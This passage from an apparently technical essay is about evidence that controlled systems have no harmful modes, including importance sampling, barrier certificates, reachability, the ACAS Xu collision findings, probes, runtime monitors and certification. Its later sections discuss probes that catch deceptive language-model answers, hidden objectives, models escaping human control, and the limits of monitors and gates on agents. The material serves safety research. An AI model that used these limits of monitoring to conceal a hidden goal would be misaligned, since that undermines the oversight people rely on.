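The method helps when testers find failures and can run many trials. In ordinary sampling, the number of failures varies by chance from one campaign to the next, and the bound has to allow for this. A good proposal replaces a few failures of weight 1 with many of small weight, whose average varies much less. If nothing fails, there is no such variation to reduce, and the trials from suspected starts do not tighten the bound. For the braking car, with a proposal that matched the failures perfectly, the weighted bound at 95% confidence would become tighter than the ordinary one after about 15,000 trials, by which point ordinary sampling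 would have produced about 127 failures.

### When the proposal misses a failure region

An estimate can also look precise but be badly wrong. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves this for a normally distributed quantity when values at both ends count as failures but the proposal covers only one end. The motor, which fails above 1 and below −1, is one case of the theorem.

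Suppose a search finds the failures on the right and stops. The testers centre their proposal on 1, keep the standard deviation of 0.25, and run 10,000 trials, about half of which fail. They estimate a failure rate of about 0.000032, with an apparent error of about 2%. This estimate is accurate for the failures on the right but omits those on the left, which bring the true rate to 0.000063.

The estimate is still unbiased because, averaged over enough campaigns, rare draws below −1 make up for the missing half. But a draw from this proposal lands there only about once in 1.6 million billion trials, with a weight of at least 26 billion, so no real campaign will contain one. Testers can't detect the problem from the usual error estimate, because they calculate it from the same one-sided draws.

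This also happens with methods that choose their own proposals. In *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) tried several on an artificial problem with two failure regions and a known answer. The *cross-entropy method* starts with an easier definition of failure, fits the proposal to the failures it finds, and tightens the definition step by step. With a one-peaked proposal, it found only one region and underestimated the failure probability by about 50%, while its apparent error was mostly below 5%. It did well with two peaks, but the researchers already knew there were two regions. *Multilevel splitting*, which repeatedly continues from the samples closest to failure, gave estimates 30 to 40% too low.

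Mixing in ordinary draws, as Dietrich and colleagues do, protects the bound more than the estimate. If half of the 10,000 trials in the motor example use ordinary starts, there is an 85% chance that none of those starts falls below −1, and the estimate is then about half the true value, as before. If one of them does fall below −1, its weight is about 2, and the estimate is several times the true value. In either case the 95% bound is at least 0.17%, well above the true rate. So the last term of the formula, which makes the bound so loose after a campaign that finds no failures, also allows for a region that the search missed.

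Uesato and colleagues warn that their estimates can also be too low if the predictor underestimates the risk of failure from some initial states. They suggest running random tests alongside the directed ones, and using the estimate from the random tests if those find several failures. This takes at most twice as many trials as random testing alone.

Arief and colleagues propose a remedy in which they assume that any start more extreme in all respects than a failing one also fails. A clean trial then rules out failure from every start that is less extreme in all respects. Treating all the remaining starts as possible failures gives an upper limit that can't leave out a failing region. The assumption holds for the motor on each side of zero, but not for the program with the failing interval at 0.70000. The researchers acknowledge that there is no guarantee without it, and say their own driving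 example only comes close to satisfying it.

### What a failed search supports

When a falsification search finds no harm, its most direct result is the smallest margin it found, and the true minimum can be lower. *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules* (2020) points out that no general algorithm can decide whether the kind of system it covers meets its specification, so a search cannot be relied on to find the exact minimum over all behaviours. A smallest margin of 1.1, for example, is evidence of safety only if the margin changes gradually between the initial states the search tried.

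A failed search does not by itself bound the failure rate. The rule of three requires independent draws from one distribution, whereas a search picks each start based on earlier results and often tries many starts close together. A thousand trials starting near 0.9 provide almost no information about starts near −0.5.

A search that finds no failures supports a claim about the region it covered, if the testers drew starts there at random. Suppose engineers fit a stronger motor that brings the device back from every start short of 2. The testers draw 500 starts from the ordinary distribution and 500 from the part of it between 1 and 2, and find no failures. They can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.6% of starts between 1 and 2 fail. Since such starts make up only 0.0063% of the ordinary distribution, they would contribute at most about four failures in ten million ordinary trials.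 The directed draws give no information about starts outside that range. For starts closer to zero, the testers have only the ordinary draws, which limit the failure rate there to 0.6%.

Some search methods have been proved to eventually find any failure that exists. Qin and colleagues prove this for their adversary, because it keeps trying every action with at least a small fixed probability. If that probability is one in ten, the proof guarantees only a 10^−20 chance per episode of trying a particular sequence of 20 actions. It therefore gives no practical assurance about a search that stopped after a few hundred episodes.

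Replaying old failures gives even weaker evidence. Uesato and colleagues tried this as a search method that needs little compute, running the finished agent from the starts where it had failed during training. This often found failures, but one humanoid agent passed from all of those starts and still failed from others. An agent can learn to handle the cases it has met without losing the underlying fault, so passing them after a repair doesn't show that the harmful mode is gone.

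The more likely a search was to find a hazard if there was one, the more its failure should raise an assessor's confidence that there is none. If she initially puts the probability of absence at 50%, a failed search that had a 90% chance of finding an existing hazard raises it to 91%. If the search had only a 1% chance, the probability rises to just 50.3%.

Testers can estimate this detection rate by running the same search on policies they know to be faulty. All ten agents in the main experiments by Uesato and colleagues had failures, and the directed search found one in each, taking no more than 56 trials on average for any agent. This is good evidence about agents that fail in similar ways to their earlier versions, but it provides no detection rate for a failing interval like the one at 0.70000, where earlier versions of the program behave normally and neighbouring starts show no loss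 of margin.

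## What evidence besides trials can support a claim of absence?

A claim of absence covers starting states that nobody has tried. Engineers can support it with a reason to think that untried states behave like tried ones, with a proof that covers every untried state, or by keeping the system out of states they haven't verified. Each approach needs what Liu calls a bridge assumption, which trials that reveal no harm can't establish on their own.

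### Smoothness and grids

Suppose testers know that the safety margin changes by at most L·d when no starting variable changes by more than d. If a trial has a margin above m, every start within m/L of it in each variable must also have a margin above zero, so the trial clears a whole cell of half-width m/L. If testers cover the range with such cells and find a margin above m at the centre of each one, they have certified absence for the range.

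With an L of 5 and an m of 0.5, the half-width is 0.1. If each variable runs from 0 to 1, five cells cover it, and the number of trials is 5 to the power of the number of variables:

| Starting variables | Trials | Time at a millisecond each | Time at a minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 0.025 seconds | 25 minutes |
| 6 | 15,625 | 16 seconds | 11 days |
| 12 | 244 million | 2.8 days | 464 years |

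Twelve variables is not an unusual number. The simulated quadrotor in the importance-sampling experiments had that many.

L also has to be valid everywhere in the range, and it can grow exponentially with the length of the trial. In the motor example, the distance between two runs grows by at most a factor of e^T in T seconds, so e^T is a safe value for L. Starts just beyond 1 really do separate that fast. Suppose the testers want to certify every start from −0.99 to 0.99. All the margins there are at least 1.01, so they can set m to 1:

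| Length of each trial | Safe value of L | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2.7 | 3 |
| 4 seconds | 55 | 55 |
| 8 seconds | 2,981 | 2,952 |
| 20 seconds | 485 million | 480 million |

The device is no more dangerous in a 20-second trial than in a 1-second one, but the calculation has to allow for the fastest separation anywhere. Between −0.99 and 0.99, the margin is exactly 2 minus the starting distance from zero, so the true L there is 1 and a single trial from zero would certify the whole range. But anyone who knows this already knows that the device never moves farther from zero than it started, so the trial would add no evidence.

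Trials can't establish L, because the steepest change in margin between neighbouring trials may miss a steeper change between them. For the program that switches the motor off between 0.70000 and 0.70001, this estimate gives a slope of 1 unless a trial happens to land in the interval. The margin drops from 1.3 to below zero at the interval's edge, so no finite L exists. Physics may justify a limit for the machine, but justifying one for the program requires reading the program. For a neural network, engineers can calculate a valid L by multiplying together the greatest amplification in each layer, but the product is usually much larger than necessary, and a larger L requires more trials.

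### A proof for the motor

A *barrier certificate* proves absence without any trials. Engineers look for a function B of the system's state with these properties:

- B is zero or less at every permitted start.
- B is above zero at every harmful state.
- Wherever B equals zero, the closed loop makes it fall.

A run that ended in harm would have to take B up through zero, and the last property makes that impossible.

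For the motor, choose any number c between 0 and 1, permit the starts from −c to c, and let

B(x) = x² − c²

B is zero or less at all these starts. At the harmful distance of 2 it is 4 − c², which is positive. It equals zero only at c and −c, and its rate of change is 2x·x'. If c is 1/3 or more, the motor pushes with full force at c, so x' is c − 1 and the rate is

2c(c − 1)

which is negative because c is below 1. If c is less than 1/3, x' is −2c and the rate is −4c², also negative. The same holds at −c by symmetry. So no run that starts between −c and c ever leaves that interval. Every start with |x| below 1 lies inside such an interval for some c, and the hazard set contains none of them.

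The proof has no time limit, so it also covers harms that would appear only after the longest feasible trial had ended. It can also allow for disturbances. If gusts of wind push the device with a force of up to 0.1, then at c the device moves outward at a rate of at most c − 1 + 0.1. This is negative only for c below 0.9, so the certified range shrinks to starts within 0.9 of zero.

B can be hard to find. A square works for one variable, but there's no general recipe for a complicated machine, and failing to find a barrier doesn't show that the machine is unsafe. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) lists constructing barriers among the main limits of these methods.

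### Following sets instead of single runs

*Reachability analysis* calculates how a whole set of states changes over time. In the forward version, engineers take all the permitted initial states, calculate a set that contains every state the system could be in one step later, and repeat. If none of these sets contains a harmful state, they have certified that the system cannot reach one up to the last step calculated. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) explains that the method uses approximate sets because checking every behaviour one by one is infeasible when a system has infinitely many states.

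To keep the proof valid, any error in the approximate sets must make them too large. The excess can build up until the analysis proves nothing. Suppose x starts between −0.9 and 0.9 and changes by 0.1·(x + u) in each step of a tenth of a second. A crude calculation uses only the ranges of x (−0.9 to 0.9) and u (−1 to 1), so it has to allow for an x of 0.9 with a u of 1, although the motor never pushes outward. The next set runs from −1.09 to 1.09. After five steps, the set extends to 2.06 and includes harmful states, although every one of these starts is safe.

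Splitting the starts into smaller pieces fixes this. For starts from 0.8 to 0.9, the motor force is always −1, so the next set runs from 0.78 to 0.89, with no excess. But each split adds another calculation, and with many variables the number of pieces grows as quickly as the number of cells in a smoothness grid.

The backward version starts from the harm and works out which states lead to it. Lin and colleagues define the *backward reachable tube* as the set of starting states from which, under the worst possible disturbances, the system enters a failure state within the time limit whatever the controller does. For the motor without disturbances, these are the starting states from which a trial of that length ends in harm, but they are found by calculation instead of sampling. When the policy is fixed, the controller has no choices, and the tube is the hazard set for trials of that length.

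### Networks that steer aircraft into collisions

ACAS Xu is a system that determines how an unmanned aircraft should turn to avoid another aircraft, the intruder. Its designers calculated a very large table of advice, and engineers then proposed compressing it about a thousandfold into 45 small neural networks. Once a second, one of the networks selects whether the aircraft should carry on or make a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

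These networks became a standard test for verification methods, but most of the work checked them one decision at a time. A typical property is that if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the network commands a turn. This *open-loop* property doesn't show that the turn prevents a collision or that the network won't reverse it a few seconds later. Other researchers had analysed the closed loop, but only from small sets of initial states or, for a simplified version of the system, at one fixed speed for each aircraft. The designers had simulated 1.5 million encounters with noisy sensors and found near-collisions in about 1 in 10,000.

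Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove the closed loop safe over its whole range of speeds and angles. They changed the system slightly, by rounding the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before the network reads them. Within one grid cell the network then always gives the same advice, so running it once settles the whole cell, whatever its size or design. Their procedure works backwards:

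1. Divide all possible near-collisions (less than 500 feet apart horizontally, with no vertical separation) into cells.
2. For each cell, calculate exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on the rounded states there, and keep only those in which the network gives the advice that leads on to the collision.
4. Repeat until no states are left, or until the trail reaches a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system isn't yet active.

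A trail that gets that far leads to an unsafe starting state for the rounded system. Bak and Tran then replay the trail with the original networks, and use a finer grid if those networks avoid the collision.

The search usually found collisions in under a minute, and the original networks also led to collisions from the same starting states. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the network turned it back in. In another, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, as the angle to the intruder wrapped round from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran consider this jump in the input a likely cause. Anyone arguing from smoothness would have to assume that no such jump exists.

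They also ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random simulations under the same conditions, once for aircraft at the same altitude and once for aircraft that start at different altitudes and converge:

| | Same altitude | Converging altitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Average collisions per 1.5 million random starts | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Fastest own aircraft in any random collision | 452 ft/s | 343 ft/s |
| Fastest own aircraft in a collision from the backward search | 882 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

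For converging altitudes, a single batch of 1.5 million trials would have produced no collisions about 93% of the time. The collisions that random trials did find were misleading, because almost all of them involved a very slow aircraft and a fast intruder. A tester might have concluded that flying above 500 feet per second was enough to stay safe.

Bak and Tran proved that the rounded system is safe from every starting state within a narrower range, where the aircraft's own speed is between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof involved 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes on a large server. The system is unsafe between 950 and 1,000 feet per second.

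The proof covers the rounded system and not the original networks, so an operator who wants to rely on it has to fly the rounded version, which performs slightly worse. The proof also assumes perfect sensors, instant compliance with commands and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. It checks for collisions only once a second, although two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 feet per second each would cross the danger zone in less than half a second. Bak and Tran say the method could be extended to continuous time. These idealisations make the proof less convincing, although they strengthen the evidence from the collisions, which occurred even with perfect sensors.

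### Larger networks and imperfect models

The ACAS Xu networks have six layers of 50 neurons each. In *Closing the Loop* (September 2026), Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett still described scalability as the "central obstacle" and wrote that the best solvers can't yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear motion of real autonomous systems. Some solvers quickly track the set of possible states through the control loop but let that set grow too large. Others combine the network and the machine into one exact optimisation problem, which becomes unmanageable for large networks.

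Akinwande and colleagues' own method, CLIPPER, tracks how the state and the network's output depend on each other across time steps, a connection that the crude calculation for the motor lost. When its bounds are too loose to settle a case, it splits the case in two and tries again, using graphics processors to work through many cases at once. They report significant improvements over earlier solvers. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines forward and backward analysis and also reports better performance. Both methods deal with networks whose input is a short list of physical quantities. The networks that steer robot arms from camera images are much larger, and nobody can write down the set of all images that a camera might record in a kitchen.

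The guarantees that Akinwande and colleagues seek also cover only a fixed number of time steps. An analysis of the first 20 seconds of every run does not cover what happens later, unless the engineers can show that every run is back inside the set of permitted starting states by the end of those 20 seconds. They can then apply the same result to the next 20 seconds, and so on.

Even a perfect proof covers only the equations that model the device, and the device may not match them. If the motor wears until it can push with a force of only 0.8, the device fails from every start beyond 0.8, so the certificate for starts up to 0.99 is wrong even though the proof contains no error. The braking car that Dietrich and colleagues simulated had this problem, because the model that marked its starts as safe assumed stronger brakes than the car had.

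The proof changes what engineers have to test. Instead of checking whether the device fails from any of infinitely many starting states, they need to check that the motor can always deliver a force of 1 and that the device drifts no faster than x. They can measure both quantities directly, and they can build in a reserve by carrying out the proof for a motor that delivers only 0.9. The motor may still fall short in conditions nobody has tested, such as cold mornings or flat batteries, but a shortage of force is much easier to notice than a hidden starting state that leads to failure.

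### Readings from inside the policy

When a network is too large for a proof, engineers can still look inside it. A *probe* is a small classifier that reads the network's internal activity and flags runs in which the network appears to be in a hidden mode. Srivastava measures its quality as

γ = share of hidden-mode runs it flags + share of ordinary runs it leaves alone − 1

A perfect probe has a γ of 1 and a coin toss has a γ of 0. To estimate the average harm in use to within e, with a risk η of a larger error, Srivastava calculates that testers need

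18/(γ²e²) · ln(12/η)

samples. For a γ of 0.8, an e of 0.01 and an η of 0.05, that is about 1.5 million. The hazard probability under the test distribution doesn't appear in the formula, which is why Srivastava regards probes as a way round the limits on black-box tests.

However, the testers need this many samples from real use as well as from the evaluation. If they can draw starting states from real use, they could also run a trial from each one and count the harms. By the same kind of inequality that Srivastava uses, about 18,000 trials would give an equally accurate estimate. A probe is therefore worth using mainly when harm is hard to recognise from behaviour, for example because it comes long after the run. If the testers only have an imitation of real use, and it misplaces 5% of the probability, the estimate can be off by as much as five additional percentage points.

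The derivation also has a problem with rare modes. Suppose a probe is right 90% of the time, whether or not the hidden mode is present, and the mode occurs in 1% of samples and always causes harm. In 1,000 samples, the probe flags 9 of the 10 harmful ones and 99 of the 990 ordinary ones, so about 8% of the flagged samples involve harm. Srivastava's correction for the probe's mistakes should turn this 8% into the mode's true harm rate of 100%, but it gives about 9%. The paper's claim of 1.5 million therefore needs a repaired proof, at least for rare modes.

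Probes can be very accurate when researchers can produce the behaviour on demand. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, cite a study in which probes caught 95% to 99% of a language model's deceptive answers, with a 1% false alarm rate. The researchers could measure this because they had examples of deception. Testers have no examples of a harmful mode that nobody has seen, so they can't measure how often a probe would flag it. And if the probe gives any false alarms, testers would expect a few flags even from a policy with no hidden mode. Probe readings can be evidence against a hidden mode, but they don't show that the hazard set is empty.

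### Permitting only verified starts

Engineers who have verified part of the range can keep the system out of the rest. For the motor, they could install a gate that allows starts only within 0.9 of zero. Under the original test distribution, the gate would block about 3 starts in 10,000. The order to switch off the 787's power regularly was a restriction of this kind.

A gate works only if it is safe not to start. An operator can leave a robot arm switched off when objects are out of place, but a driver-assistance system can't avoid starting with a short gap when another car has just cut in.

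A monitor can protect the system after it has started. Suppose the motor's engineers don't trust the policy at all, so they add a simple monitor that takes over whenever the device is more than 0.9 from zero and pushes it back with full force. The worst possible policy would push outward with full force, so at 0.9 the device would be moving at 1.9 per second and would reach 1 after 0.051 seconds. If the monitor can detect the crossing and reverse the motor within 0.05 seconds, no start within 0.9 leads to harm, whatever the policy does. This holds even for the program with the failing interval at 0.70000, and the engineers don't need to know that the interval exists. They verify the monitor, which is simple enough to prove correct.

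The monitor reduces performance somewhat, because it also interrupts policies that would have recovered without it. It must also act while recovery is still possible, because beyond 1 no fallback that uses the same motor can bring the device back.

Software agents can also have gates, which check each action before it takes effect. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) shows that a gate's guarantee is only as reliable as the facts the gate can check. A gate can enforce a daily limit on payments to one person exactly, because it can add up the payments. Enforcing a rule against emailing personal data requires judging what counts as personal data, and that judgement can be wrong. Ray also notes that blocking an action changes what the agent tries next, so records of an agent running without a gate may not show how it will behave with one.

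### When the start is measured wrongly

The gate relies on a measurement of the starting state, which can differ from the true state. If the sensor can be off by 0.05, a device that reads 0.9 is at most 0.95 from zero, which is still safe. If it can be off by 0.15, the device may really be at 1.05, and the gate then admits a start from the hazard set. The limit on the reading must therefore be below the edge of the verified set by at least the largest possible error.

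Many sensors have no upper limit on their error. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, for example, the gate at 0.9 admits a start at 1.01 about 1.4% of the time. Harm becomes very unlikely, but the engineers can now make a claim only about its rate, not its absence.

Wrong measurements affect the policy as well as the gate. Standard reachability analysis, Lin and colleagues point out, assumes the controller knows the true state. They instead assume that the measurement error takes the worst value within fixed limits at every moment. For the motor, the result depends sharply on the limit. With errors of up to 0.66, every start within 1 of zero remains safe, because the reading at the edge is still more than 1/3 and the policy pushes with full force. With a steady error of 0.67, the device eventually fails from every start, including zero.

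The limit on the error is therefore a crucial assumption, and it's very hard to justify for a camera. Lin and colleagues say that engineers can always choose a limit large enough to contain every error that occurs in use, although a larger limit makes the result more pessimistic. But they have to choose it before use, and if a neural network estimates the position from images, the evidence for the limit is usually another set of trials, which leaves the same uncertainty about untried images.

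A fault in a shared sensor can also defeat every protection at once. If the sensor is stuck at zero, the gate admits every start, the policy leaves the motor off and the monitor never takes over. Giving the monitor its own sensor prevents this, but neither sensor helps with a variable that nobody thought to measure. A gate on the Patriot battery that checked the missile's speed and direction, but not the time since the last restart, would have let every failing start through.

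### What certifiers ask for

Aviation authorities don't ask manufacturers to demonstrate extreme software reliability by testing alone. Their guidance for airborne software, DO-178C, sets objectives for how a manufacturer specifies, writes, reviews and tests a program, and these are stricter when a failure would be more serious. For the most critical software, tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

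This can reveal failures that random trials miss. The program with the failing interval has to check whether its first reading is above 0.70000 and below 0.70001. To meet the objective, at least one test must use a reading that satisfies both conditions, and that test triggers the failure. But the objective is much less useful for a neural network, which performs nearly the same multiplications and additions for every input, so a few runs exercise all of its code and reveal very little about how it behaves on rare inputs.

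ISO 21448 covers hazards in road vehicles that arise even though nothing has broken, as a harmful mode can. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers have to make the known hazardous scenarios safe and look for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low. Trials can help to establish that, but the standard doesn't require developers to show that no unknown hazardous scenarios remain.

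Seth and Sankarapu argue that AI regulation now requires evidence of absence. They examined 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments and concluded that many presuppose evidence that a model has no hidden objectives or won't escape human control, while the methods in use mostly observe behaviour. They consider behavioural tests sufficient for showing that a capability is present or that bias is within certain limits, but not for showing that deception or a hidden objective is absent. This is the two-policy argument from black-box testing applied to regulation.

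It is debatable how far the law demands proof of absence. California's SB-53, one of Seth and Sankarapu's clearest cases, requires developers to report on how they assess catastrophic risk and to disclose serious incidents. Seth and Sankarapu infer the demand for proof of absence from what they believe would make such a report meaningful. They acknowledge that parts of their coding depend on judgement, and they checked only four of the 21 instruments against the original legal text.

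One proposal is for regulators to separate claims that behavioural tests can support from claims that a harmful mode is absent. Developers would also give evidence from inside the model to outside evaluators, who already test models before release under voluntary agreements. This evidence would include an experiment that alters parts of the network to see which ones cause the behaviour, a comparison of the network before and after safety training, and a probe. An independent verifier would have to reproduce all three.

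Seth and Sankarapu also answer the objection that better behavioural tests, combined with a structured safety argument, are enough, as they are in aviation and medicine. They reply that engineers in those fields understand much better how things fail, and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions of use. This describes an aircraft's wings better than its software. The 787's counters had nothing to do with the limits of flight, and ACAS Xu's networks failed within the range of speeds they were trained for.

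Another objection is that operators can limit the damage by controlling how they deploy a model, whether or not it has a hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu see such controls as a complement, because a control limits the risk only while it works and doesn't show what the model itself would do. For the motor, however, the monitor supported a claim of absence for the whole system without any claim about the policy. If a monitor can measure the harm and stop it in time, a regulator may not need to know whether the policy has a hidden mode.

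Seth and Sankarapu think the strongest objection is that evidence from inside the model may be just as fragile. A verifier might reproduce a probe's result perfectly even though the probe tracks something irrelevant to safety. They hope that agreement between three different methods makes this less likely. But their proposed threshold for a probe still depends on how well it performs on prepared scenarios, so the verifier must still assume that untried cases resemble the tried ones. They propose a pilot to test whether verifiers can reproduce such evidence reliably, and say that if verifiers can't, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to prove.
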